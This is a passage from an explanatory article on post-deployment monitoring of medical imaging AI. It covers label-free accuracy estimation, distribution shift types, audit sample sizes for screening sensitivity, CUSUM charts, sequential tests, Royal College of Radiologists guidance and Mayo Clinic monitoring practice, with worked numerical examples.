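| Satellite photographs | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Everyday objects, collected again | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, unfamiliar kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate in all four rows, but its error nearly tripled when the new images showed kinds of plant or animal that were absent from the training data but belonged to categories that were in it. COVID-19 pneumonia was this type of shift, a new kind of case within an existing category. Confidence is least reliable as a guide to accuracy under this type of shift, which is when a hospital would most want an estimate.

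### When agreement tracks accuracy

Agreement between models can be a better guide if the owner has a set of them. When researchers plot each model's accuracy on old images against its accuracy on new ones, the points often fall on a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when this happens with neural networks, the agreement between pairs of models falls on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the owner can fit the line to the agreement between models and use it to estimate each model's accuracy on new images from its accuracy on old ones.

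For example, suppose one pair of models agrees on 80% of the old images and 60% of the new ones, and another pair agrees on 90% and 75%. The line through these points is

new = 1.5 × old − 60.

A model that was 86% accurate on the old images should then be about 69% accurate on the new ones. With more pairs, the owner can check whether the agreement points form a line, and should discard the estimate if they don't.

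That check is useful but incomplete, because it tests whether agreement between models follows a line, not whether accuracy follows the same line. Models trained on the same pre-2020 X-rays could all mistake COVID-19 for the same familiar disease, and so agree with one another while being wrong. The paper reports the pattern across many datasets but does not claim it is universal. A hospital that has bought a single product also has no set of models to compare.

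*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also uses disagreement, but to raise an alarm rather than to estimate accuracy. The method is meant to respond to harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. The paper proves that it does so under certain assumptions, and reports that detection rates varied noticeably between runs.

Agreement between doctors and the AI is a weaker substitute for labels because doctors' habits change too. In the NHS simulation, Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, acceptance showed no trend. At the other, their fitted model implies a rise from about 70% to 83%, although neither AI product had been updated. The readers may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The study could not distinguish the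 two because it had no correct answers to compare against.

### The same images with different accuracies

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy in every situation from old labelled images and new unlabelled ones. The new images can be used to estimate P(X), the distribution of images, but accuracy also depends on P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image. Without an assumption that determines P(Y|X), the same images are consistent with several different accuracies.

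In a simplified example, a clinic's model labels an X-ray as pneumonia if it shows a shadow and as no pneumonia if it is clear. Among 1,000 patients seen before COVID-19, 200 have pneumonia. Shadows appear on the X-rays of 180 of them and of 80 of the 800 others, so the model is right for 180 + 720 = 900 patients, or 90%.

A year later, half of the X-rays show a shadow, up from 26%. The table gives three possible explanations. The clinic sees 500 X-rays with a shadow and 500 without in all three, and the model's outputs are the same in each.

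| What has changed | Patients with pneumonia | Positive calls that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More shadows, each as likely as before to be pneumonia (covariate shift) | 360 | 69% | 83% |
| More pneumonia, which looks the same as before (label shift) | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| A harmless condition now causes similar shadows (concept shift) | 200 | 36% | 66% |

Suppose the model's confidence was perfectly calibrated on the old patients, at 69% for a shadow and 97% for a clear image. Its average confidence on the new images is 83%. As an estimate of accuracy, this is correct for the covariate shift, seven points too low for the label shift and 17 points too high for the concept shift. A more elaborate method could be designed to give 90% or 66% instead, but it would then be wrong for the other two shifts. More unlabeled images would not help, because all three shifts would produce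 the same mix of images.

Garg and colleagues make the same argument with continuous data and conclude that their own method, ATC, must also fail under some shifts. They defend ATC on the grounds that it works under many of the shifts that occur in practice, and they prove that it works under some simplified shifts. In one of these, a model relies partly on a misleading cue, and the cue becomes more or less reliable.

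### How good the estimates are on medical images

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested the methods on three large public collections of chest X-rays. They trained models on one collection to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, then applied the models to the other two.

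Overall accuracy is of limited use in medicine, so they extended ATC to estimate the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. They set one threshold for images the model calls positive and another for those it calls negative. Suppose the model makes 100 positive calls and 900 negative ones. If 60% of the positive calls exceed their threshold, the estimate is 60 true positives and 40 false positives. If 95% of the negative calls exceed theirs, the estimate is 855 true negatives and 45 false negatives. Estimated sensitivity is then 60/(60 + 45), or 57%. Because there are so many negative calls, a small error in the percentage for them can cause a large error in sensitivity. At 97% instead of 95%, the estimate would be 27 false negatives and a sensitivity of 69%.

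The measured errors of this version, again in percentage points, follow that pattern.

| Quantity estimated | Error on the same collection | Error on a different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Specificity | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Sensitivity | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| Share of positive calls that are right | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Flühmann and colleagues' estimates of sensitivity were typically off by 10 points, which would hide many of the losses a hospital cares about. The estimates could reveal a drop as large as the 25-point gap between Siemens and Philips machines in Switzerland, but not a five-point decline. Flühmann and colleagues describe their estimates as reliable, and the estimates were certainly better than those of the earlier method, which was off by 48 points on the share of positive calls that were correct in a different collection.

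As the theory predicts, how well the methods worked depended on the type of shift. In one experiment, the team added white bars to the sides of images, mostly those of sick patients, so that the model learned to rely on the bars. When they made the bars a less reliable cue, the accuracy estimates fell along with the true accuracy but were too high. In another experiment, they varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%, and every method failed systematically. A seasonal wave of pneumonia would be this second type of shift.

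Results in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) suggest that estimates of a model's performance improve when its owner knows what kind of change to expect. The paper evaluates a model on counterfactual images, which imitate how existing images would look after a change of scanner or patient group. For scanner changes, the predicted and real changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of the simpler image alterations. The rank correlation was only 0.49, so the method separated large losses from small ones better than it ordered similar cases. For changes in patient demographics, it predicted the direction of the performance change correctly 83% of the time. A hospital could use such a test before buying a scanner, but not for a change it doesn't know about.

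Choosing between models may also be easier than estimating how accurate each one is. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six general-purpose chest X-ray models for a new hospital without using labels from that hospital. At best, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, which means two adjacent models were swapped. The ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough to use, and the paper calls estimating performance on unlabelled data an open problem.

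### What to do after an alarm

Kore and colleagues suggest using an alarm to decide when to pay for labels. This is a sound use because a labelled check can distinguish the three explanations in the clinic example, which an alarm can't do. An alarm alone doesn't justify withdrawing a model, since the shift may not affect its accuracy. It also doesn't justify realigning the scores automatically, because realignment can cause missed cancers if the patients have changed rather than the scanner.

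While the labels are being collected, the owner can look for a cause. Badea and colleagues recommend responding to an alarm about features by investigating how the hospital acquires and processes its images. If the alarm comes from a signal that has been shown to predict harm, they consider stronger steps reasonable, such as human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version. An owner who finds a new scanner or a faulty image setting can check the affected images first.

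The labelled sample has to represent the current patients, as Kore and colleagues also note. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of men and 20% of women. Its overall error rate is 6.5% when 90% of the clinic's patients are men, and 18.5% when 90% are women. If the patients change from the first mix to the second, an auditor who still draws 90 men and 10 women for every check will still measure 6.5%. A drift alarm is useful here because it shows that the sampling plan is out of date, even though the model performs exactly as before on each group.

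The owner also needs to test the model on labelled images when there has been no alarm, because a monitor that uses only images and model outputs cannot detect a change in doctors' criteria for a diagnosis.

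## How many labelled cases a re-evaluation needs, and how long an alarm takes

The number of labelled cases a re-evaluation needs depends mainly on how small a loss it has to detect. Suppose a breast screening service adopted a model with a sensitivity of 90% and wants to know whether it has fallen to 85%. For a single rate, the usual sample-size formula is

n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

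Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ is the changed rate. With z_α = 1.645, the service has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. With z_β = 0.842, it has an 80% chance of detecting a real fall to p₁, known as the power of the test. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives

n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05]² ≈ 252.

All 252 must be women with cancer, because women without cancer don't affect the sensitivity estimate. If six women in a thousand have cancer, the service needs about 42,000 screens to include that many. It would raise an alarm if the model flagged fewer than 219 of the 252 cancers.

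Recall rates are much quicker to check, since every woman counts. The table assumes 30,000 screens a year.

| Change to detect | Cases needed | Screens needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity from 90% to 80% | 69 cancers | 11,500 | 5 months |
| Sensitivity from 90% to 85% | 252 cancers | 42,000 | 17 months |
| Sensitivity from 90% to 87.5% | 953 cancers | 159,000 | 5 years |
| Recall rate from 5% to 6% | 3,100 women | 3,100 | 5 to 6 weeks |
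| Recall rate from 10% to 30% | about 20 women | about 20 | 1 day |

Detecting a loss half as large takes nearly four times as many cancers. The last row roughly matches what happened in Grampian, where a software upgrade tripled the AI's recall rate. The formula is only approximate for such small samples, but a service that plotted each machine separately would have seen that jump within days.

The 17-month figure is optimistic. The calculation treats the original 90% sensitivity as exact, when it is usually an estimate from a test set. If the service must estimate both the old and new sensitivity from equal numbers of cases, it needs about 540 cancers for each. Interval cancers add a delay because they may be found years after the screen. To detect a five-point fall separately in each of four breast-density groups, a service needs 252 cancers per group, which would take more than five years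 to collect even if the groups were equally large.

### Where the tolerance goes

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as a series of formal tests with a stated tolerance for performance loss and known error rates. Their main test assumes that any loss is within the tolerance and raises an alarm only if the data contradict this. A variant compares current performance with a fixed minimum instead of the original level.

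Suppose the service can tolerate a sensitivity of 85% but nothing lower. The 252-cancer test is then the wrong one, because it is designed to detect any fall from 90%. To show that sensitivity is below 85%, the service has to choose a lower sensitivity that it wants to detect. If it chooses 80%, the formula gives about 341 cancers.

To show that the model is still good enough, the service could instead assume that sensitivity is 85% or lower and test whether the data contradict that. This takes about 282 cancers if the true sensitivity is still 90%.

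With only 50 cancers, a test that assumes the model is fine would miss a real fall from 90% to 85% about two times in three. A test that assumes the model has become unacceptable would usually fail to clear it, even if nothing had changed. Dolin and colleagues recommend their main test, which is the first kind, for demonstrating sustained performance. I think the second kind is the right one for that purpose, because the absence of an alarm in a small sample is weak evidence that performance has held up.

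### A control chart, worked by hand

The sample-size formula applies to one test at a planned time. A control chart updates with every new result, so it can raise an alarm at any time. One type, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, dates from the 1950s. It adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tested it in a 2024 paper, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*.

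It keeps two running totals, one for rises and one for falls:

S_hi(i) = max(0, S_hi(i − 1) + xᵢ − μ₀ − K)

S_lo(i) = max(0, S_lo(i − 1) + μ₀ − K − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the performance measured on day i and μ₀ is its normal average. K is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up in the totals. The chart raises an alarm when either total exceeds a limit H. Users normally set K = kσ and H = hσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the daily results.

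In this invented example, μ₀ = 0.86, σ = 0.05, k = 0.6 and h = 4. This gives K = kσ = 0.03 and H = hσ = 0.20, so each day adds 0.83 − xᵢ to the total for falls.

| Day | Measured performance | Added to the total | Total for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.78 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.80 | +0.03 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.76 | +0.07 | 0.15 |
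| 7 | 0.84 | −0.01 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.75 | +0.08 | 0.22 (alarm) |

The alarm comes from a run of poor days, since no single day is very unusual. Even day 8 is only 2.2 standard deviations below normal. The total for rises stays at zero because performance never exceeds 0.89.

### The trade-off between delay and false alarms

Prathapan and colleagues drew daily results from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 and abruptly lowered its average from 0.86 to 0.83. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of four settings.

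| k | h | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 26.5 days | 404 days |
| 0.6 | 5 | 37.2 days | 1,251 days |
| 1 | 4 | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 1 | 5 | 424 days | 62,519 days |

At the first setting, the hospital would learn of the fall in under four weeks but would investigate a false alarm about every 13 months. At the last setting, false alarms would be about 171 years apart, but the hospital would use the worse model for 14 months before finding out.

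Much of that delay comes from a poor choice of k. The fall from 0.86 to 0.83 is 0.6 standard deviations. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university slides by Bourazas (2026), explains that k should be half the shift to be detected, here 0.3. That choice gives the shortest delay for any given rate of false alarms. With k = 0.6, the average day after the fall adds zero to the total for falls, so the total has no tendency to grow. With k = 1, the average day subtracts 0.02, and the alarm is raised only after a chance run of bad days.

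A standard approximation shows how much a better k would help. The average time until one of the two totals crosses its limit is about

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²),

where Δ is the shift in standard deviations minus k, and b is h + 1.166. (When Δ is zero, the result is b².) This reproduces the four delays in the table to within 3%. With k = 0.3 and h = 15.5, it gives a false alarm about every 61,000 days and a delay of about 50 days. The hospital would therefore wait about one-eighth as long as at the FDA team's last setting, with almost the same protection against false alarms. At the first setting's false-alarm rate, the gain is small, with a delay of about 22 days instead of 26.5.

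Prathapan later presented AIM-CU, a tool that takes the user's acceptable false-alarm rate, calculates the chart's settings, and estimates the delay before an alarm.

The false-alarm figures also depend on the charted values following a bell curve. When the team instead charted the AUC of a small simulated classifier, with the same average fall and standard deviation, the delays were similar but false alarms were much more frequent at the strict settings. With k = 1 and h = 5, a false alarm occurred every 9,935 days instead of every 62,519. A hospital should check its settings against its own past results before relying on a published table.

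### A day on the chart is a batch of labels

The simulation measures time in days, but a hospital needs to know how many labelled cases each day's result requires. At a rate of 86%, a daily result with a standard deviation of 0.05 requires about 48 labelled cases. The 26.5-day delay at the first setting therefore requires about 1,270 cases.

If the rate is sensitivity, each of those cases must be a cancer. The screening service above has 180 cancers a year, so it would need more than three months to collect enough for one point on the chart. The average delay would then be about seven years, and changing the chart's settings could not make up for the shortage of cancers. A single test for the same fall, from 86% to 83%, needs about 874 cancers, which would take nearly five years to collect.

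Prathapan and colleagues therefore monitored specificity in their experiment with real mammograms. They took 12,800 examinations of women without cancer from a collection at Emory University and ran the winning model from a public competition on 100 of them a day. After 60 days, they began to smooth the images with a noise-removing filter, as a hospital might if it changed its image processing. Specificity rose from 0.837 to 0.876.

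With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the chart detected the change after 3.1 days on average and gave a false alarm every 285 days. Raising h to 5 increased the delay to 4.1 days and the time between false alarms to 990 days. With k = 1, the delays were 7.1 days for h = 4 and 8.9 days for h = 5, and false alarms were very rare.

Detection in a hospital will probably be somewhat slower than this. The daily standard deviation was 0.025, whereas 100 independent examinations at a specificity of 0.837 would give 0.037, probably because the team counted images and there were nearly five per examination. If a hospital counts one result per woman, the approximation above gives a delay of nearly eight days at the first setting instead of three or four.

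The false-alarm intervals are also uncertain, since each run had only 60 days before the change. The 14,979 days for k = 1 and h = 4 is based on about four false alarms in 1,000 runs. For k = 0.5 and h = 5, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an average of 465 observations between false alarms, less than half of the 990 in the experiment. The experiment's runs were short and each started from zero, which probably explains part of the difference. A hospital planning its workload should use the textbook figure.

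The change lowered scores for healthy images, which looked like an improvement but may come with missed cancers, as in the earlier upgrade example. At 100 screens a day, the 60 days after the change would include only about 36 cancers, too few to tell whether sensitivity had fallen.

Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, did chart sensitivity, using mammograms from the same Emory collection. They ran 200 batches of 1,000 images. Halfway through, they raised by 30 percentage points the share of images from women aged 80 or over, for whom their model was less sensitive. They report a minimal delay and few false alarms. Each batch contained only about 34 positives. These were findings that a radiologist had called suspicious or worse, which are easier to collect than confirmed cancers. They also drew the batches by resampling,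 so the same images recurred. In another test, they increased the share of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, who had only 67 positive images in the whole collection. Real batches would vary more, and the chart would probably be slower.

### When performance falls slowly

Prathapan and colleagues tested only sudden changes. Suppose instead that performance falls from 0.86 to 0.83 in a straight line over a year. We can estimate the delay by treating the chance of an alarm on any day as one divided by the average delay for a sudden fall as large as the total fall so far. At the FDA team's first setting, the daily chance of an alarm for a fall starts at about 1 in 670, rises to 1 in 100 when performance is halfway down, and reaches 1 in 27 at the end of the year.

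| Settings | Time between false alarms | Delay after a sudden fall | Delay when the fall takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.6, h = 4 | 404 days | 26.5 days | about 170 days |
| k = 1, h = 5 | 62,519 days | 424 days | about 700 days |
| k = 0.3, h = 15.5 | about 61,000 days | about 50 days | about 270 to 320 days |

The delays in the last column are counted from the first day of the decline. The bottom row gives a range from two methods because the total in that chart builds up too slowly for the first method to be reliable. The second method ignores random variation, which would usually bring the alarm forward a little. If performance falls by r standard deviations a day, the total starts to grow after k/r days and reaches the limit h after another √(2h/r) days. With r = 0.6/365, that gives 183 + 137 = 320 days.

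At the first setting, the average alarm comes when performance has dropped by only 1.4 points, but about one chart in three would have raised an alarm within 170 days even if nothing had changed. Someone who investigated the alarm might find a loss too small to confirm and dismiss it. The chart with k = 0.3 has almost no false alarms, but it doesn't raise a real one until performance has fallen by 2.2 to 2.6 of the three points.

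A chart can also miss a slow decline if its owner keeps recalculating the baseline, just as a drift detector can if its reference window moves. Prathapan and colleagues note that a CUSUM chart needs a start-up period of normal operation to establish the average and standard deviation. If the owner recalculates the average every quarter, a loss of three points a year appears as a gap of only about 0.15 standard deviations, well below the allowance in any of these charts. The owner should keep the original baseline until there is a documented reason to change it.

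The start-up period also has to be long enough to estimate the average accurately. With 30 days of data, the standard error of the average is 0.009. If the estimate is too high by that much, the first chart will give a false alarm for a fall about every 200 days instead of every 670.

Industrial statisticians have long studied how a steady trend affects control charts. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) compared several types of chart, including CUSUM, and Gan's *Average Run Lengths for Cumulative Sum Control Charts Under Linear Trend* (1996) dealt with CUSUM specifically. For medical AI, Dolin and colleagues still list detecting gradual decline from limited data, especially in subgroups of patients, as an open problem.

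### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A hospital may prefer a series of ordinary tests to a control chart. The 5% false-alarm rate in the sample-size formula applies to each test, so false alarms build up as they do with weekly drift detectors. If nothing has changed, monthly tests on new cases have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year.

Adding each month's cases to all the earlier ones only partly limits false alarms. Successive results then overlap, so the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly, but it still rises with every check, and with enough checks a false alarm is practically certain. This happens because the estimate fluctuates around the true value as data accumulate, and a hospital that checks it continually will act on the worst estimate instead of a typical one.

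Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with simulated data. They used a standard lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time, and it was when they calculated it once per simulation. When they recalculated it as data arrived, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of simulations.

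Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two ways of extending the Bonferroni correction to an open-ended series of tests. Suppose the total allowance for false alarms is 5%. If each test gets half the allowance of the one before, the tenth gets 0.005%. If the allowance shrinks with the square of the test's number, the tenth gets 0.03%. Either way, later tests become so strict that they need far more data to detect a real loss. The correction also wastes information because it doesn't account for the overlap between tests that share most of their cases.

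### Tests that allow for continuous checking

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, however often the owner looks. Their test raises an alarm when

lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the original error rate + tolerance.

Suppose a model made errors on 10% of 1,000 test images, and the upper bound on its true error rate is 12.5%. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm threshold is 17.5%. If the lower bound on the error rate in deployment is three points below the observed rate, the observed rate has to exceed 20.5% to trigger an alarm. As labelled cases accumulate, the lower bound moves closer to the observed rate, so a smaller rise is enough. In one of the paper's simulations, uncertainty from the original 1,000 cases alone added about 2.5 points to the threshold. A larger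 initial test set reduces this margin and makes later alarms faster.

The method also works when labels arrive late or in batches, as they do in screening. In a test with handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas fed a network 50 images at a time and set a tolerance of ten points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them didn't consistently harm the network's performance, but moving them sideways did, although people would see that as the mildest change. This is a good reason to measure errors instead of judging a shift by how the images look.

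When the error rate may keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas test its average since monitoring began, which delays detection of a gradual decline. If errors increase steadily from the first day, the average rises only half as much as the current rate. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the test can't correctly raise an alarm until the current rate is ten points worse.

A long good record delays the alarm further. Suppose a model works well for two years and its error rate then jumps by ten points. Its average error rate since the start will take another two years to rise by five points.

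The owner can avoid this by starting a new test at every time step and acting on the first alarm from any of them. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this approach, but its guarantee is weaker. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. With δ at 5% and daily steps, the guaranteed minimum for that average is only 20 days. Matching the 404 days of the FDA team's first chart requires a δ of about 0.25%.

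*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) applies another method to a model that works normally until some unknown date and then gets worse. With this method too, a smaller rise in the error rate takes longer to detect on average.

### Adding machine labels to a few real ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to reduce the number of labels. A second model labels a large number of images, and experts label a few. The estimated error rate is

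the rate according to machine labels on the unlabelled images + (the true rate − the rate according to machine labels) on the expert-labelled images.

Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 12% of 1,500 images when judged by machine labels, and these images have no expert labels. On 100 other images that have both kinds of label, it is wrong on 15 when judged by the expert labels and 11 when judged by the machine labels. The machine labels therefore understate the error rate by four percentage points on those 100 images, and adding this to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%.

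The correction removes the average bias of the machine labels, however bad they are. Unlike the label-free estimates in the previous section, the method therefore doesn't depend on assumptions about the shift. But how many expert labels it saves depends on the quality of the machine labels. If they misjudge whether the deployed model was right on six of the 100 images, the standard error falls from 3.6 points with the expert labels alone to about 2.6, which would otherwise take nearly 200 expert labels. If they misjudge 20 images, the standard error is 4.5 points, worse than using the expert labels alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore weight the machine labels by how well they have matched the expert labels so far.

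To test the method on gradual change, the team slowly added noise to small photographs. At each step, the monitor received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version with only real labels raised one at about step 800. A method without labels raised no alarm.

The delay after crossing the limit therefore fell by about a fifth, but the total number of expert labels fell by only 5%. The gain was small partly because the corrected estimate can fall below 0 or exceed 1, so the test needs wider bounds. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, and a lower one would have lengthened the delays of both versions.

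### Choosing which images to label

A hospital can also learn more from each label by choosing deliberately which images to label. Suppose a model is confident about 80% of its images and wrong on 2% of those, and uncertain about the other 20% and wrong on 30% of those. Its overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. If an auditor labels 500 images at random, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points.

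In stratified sampling, the auditor samples confident and uncertain images separately. The best sample size for each group is proportional to the group's share of all images times the standard deviation of its errors, which is √(p(1 − p)) for an error rate of p. Here, that gives about 275 confident images and 225 uncertain ones. The standard error falls to 0.9 percentage points, and simple random sampling would need about 850 images to match it.

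The auditor must weight each group's error rate by that group's real share, updated for each audit. A plain average over the 500 images would give an error rate of 14.6%, nearly twice the true rate, because uncertain images make up almost half the sample.

Active sampling means choosing images to label one at a time, usually those whose labels should be most informative. Dolin and colleagues suggest focusing on images the model is uncertain about, because it often performs worst on them. They also cite work showing that active labelling can increase a test's power while keeping it valid. Zhang and colleagues cite published versions of their type of estimate for both stratified and active sampling.

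A model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy on new kinds of case, such as COVID-19 pneumonia, so an active sampler that relies on confidence may skip every image the model gets wrong. Every image therefore needs some chance of selection, and the auditor has to record that chance and weight the result by its inverse. An image with a 10% chance of selection should count ten times as much as one that was certain to be chosen.

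None of these methods solves the shortage of cancers in screening, because nobody knows in advance which women have the disease. Services that use the same model can pool their cases. Five services with 30,000 screens a year each would collect 252 cancers in a little over three months, while one service alone would need 17 months. But pooling can hide a serious loss of performance at one service, as it could have in DeepHealth's analysis, so each service should still chart its recall rate separately for each machine.

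## What rules require and what hospitals do

The Royal College of Radiologists gives its British members detailed advice on checking AI after installation, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), but lets them set the timetable. It sets out four steps for hospital departments. A department first lists its AI products and their versions. It then decides what to monitor: whether staff use each product as intended, whether the product processes every image it should, and whether its findings are accurate.

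In the third step, the department collects data. The college recommends regularly auditing the AI against a reference standard, ideally pathology or the patient's eventual outcome, and counting how often the AI and the radiologists disagree. It also advises checking each scanner and type of image-processing software. Finally, the department acts on any problems by contacting the vendor, reporting incidents to the national regulator and warning other hospitals that use the same product.

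The college asks each department to choose its own audit frequency, sample size and threshold for action, in proportion to clinical risk and workload. It suggests regular audits for urgent findings, such as a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and lighter checks where the risk is lower. It also compares monitoring to an MOT, the British roadworthiness test. The comparison is odd because the guidance sets no interval, whereas the law requires an MOT every year for most cars over three years old.

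### Disagreement rising from 3% to 8%

In the college's example of a trigger, disagreement between the AI and radiologists about pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audit cycles. The department could then review the affected cases and watch all pneumothorax findings more closely until it knows the cause.

A rise from 3% to 8% could be due to chance if the audits are small, and the example doesn't include the number of cases. With 100 cases in each audit, disagreements would rise from three to eight. If 11 disagreements were split at random between two audits of equal size, the second would have eight or more about 11% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a department needs about 260 cases per audit.

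Disagreement also doesn't show whether the AI or the radiologists have changed, so someone has to look at the images again.

In the simpler of the college's two audit designs, auditors review only the X-rays that the AI flagged. Suppose 1,000 X-rays include 40 with a pneumothorax, and the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% while it continues to raise 20 false alarms. The number of correct flags falls from 36 to 28, so the share of correct flags falls only from 64% to 58%. With about 50 flags to review, an auditor could easily attribute this drop to chance and miss the 20-point loss of sensitivity.

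In the fuller design, the hospital searches the radiologists' reports for pneumothorax, compares them with the AI's findings and has an expert settle the differences. This would reveal the loss in this example, but not a pneumothorax that both the AI and the radiologist overlooked, because nobody re-examines cases where they agree.

The college suggests auditing in shadow mode first, when clinicians can't see the AI's output. A department can then count the cases that radiologists missed and the AI would have caught. Once the AI is live, its output influences the radiologists' reports, so the two are no longer independent. A department that skipped shadow mode could instead run the AI on X-rays taken before it was installed.

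The college also urges particular care after software updates. In one of its case studies, a hospital ran the old and new versions of a lung-nodule measuring tool on the same CT scans. The versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up plan. The case study doesn't establish which version was right, but the hospital couldn't judge whether a nodule had grown by comparing a measurement from the new version with one from the old.

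The other case study retells the Grampian mammography upgrade, but it wrongly attributes a recall rate of nearly 50% to the upgrade. Most of the excess recalls came from the AI's original threshold.

### Seventeen algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built itself. Most outline or measure organs, or improve images, rather than diagnose disease. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week, but one that measures body composition accounts for over three-quarters of the runs. The team began monitoring in earnest in spring 2024.

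| How often | What the team checks |
|---|---|
| Daily | Automatic alerts about technical failures and high memory use; error reports from staff |
| Weekly | Number of runs, failures, use by radiologists, and changes in scanners, image settings and patients |
| Yearly | All the year's data and users' opinions; for some algorithms, the AI's outlines against versions corrected by specialists |

The weekly checks use control charts and tests for distribution shift. For image settings and patient characteristics, the team bases its limits on the data used to develop each algorithm, and widens them only after confirming that the algorithm works under the new conditions. This avoids a moving baseline, which can hide a slow decline.

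Two of the problems the monitoring caught were simple. Weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres fell to zero because someone had renamed a type of MRI scan and the routing software no longer recognised it. A prostate algorithm stopped running after changes to the computer systems, and the team retired it because a suitable alternative was already in use. Before formal monitoring, the team often heard about missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them.

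A week with no runs is an obvious sign of a problem for these two algorithms, which normally run about 30 times a week. It is a weaker sign for the three that average only three or four runs a week. If runs arrive at random, an algorithm averaging three a week will have no runs in two or three weeks a year even when nothing is wrong.

The weekly review also found one new user approving body-composition results by mistake while looking for kidney-stone measurements. Approved results can enter the patient's record, so the team changed its training material.

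For one algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck, the monthly rate of technical failures climbed through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. Specialists reported individual failures, but each looked different. The pattern became clear only at the annual review, when the team split the failures by scanner. Most involved new photon-counting CT scanners, which produced larger images with thinner slices that the software could not handle. The team stopped sending it such images and developed a new model for them.

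Cook and colleagues report that specialists took a median of 19 minutes to finish a case with the AI's outline and 44 minutes without it. The algorithm runs about 159 times a week, so a 5% failure rate would add more than three hours of specialist work each week. Cook and colleagues don't report how much staff time or money monitoring takes.

The problems that the paper describes in detail were failures of routing, computing or use, which can be detected without labels. None was a gradual loss of accuracy. The paper is therefore good evidence that frequent automatic checks find broken systems, but weak evidence about how often a hospital needs to re-measure sensitivity.

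Other organisations track different signals. In April 2024, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) described how the diagnostics company Dasa monitors a model that removes noise from MRI scans. Dasa measures how closely the output resembles the input. If they are too similar, the model may be leaving noise in, and if they are too different, it may be removing anatomy. Greensboro Radiology, a US practice, was exploring using a language model to compare radiologists' reports with the AI's findings. It had also declined to use some FDA-cleared products because they performed worse than expected on its own patients.

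A hospital also has to decide who can switch a model off. Marcus Schabacker, head of the US nonprofit ECRI, urged buyers to settle this before installation, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He also questioned how much protection a radiologist's glance provides if nobody measures how often it catches an error.

### What the law requires

Most legal duties fall on manufacturers, and none of the rules in the table specifies how often anyone must re-measure a model's accuracy on new labelled cases.

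| Rule or programme | Who has to act | Interval it names |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on pre-authorised changes (not binding) | Manufacturer | None for testing |
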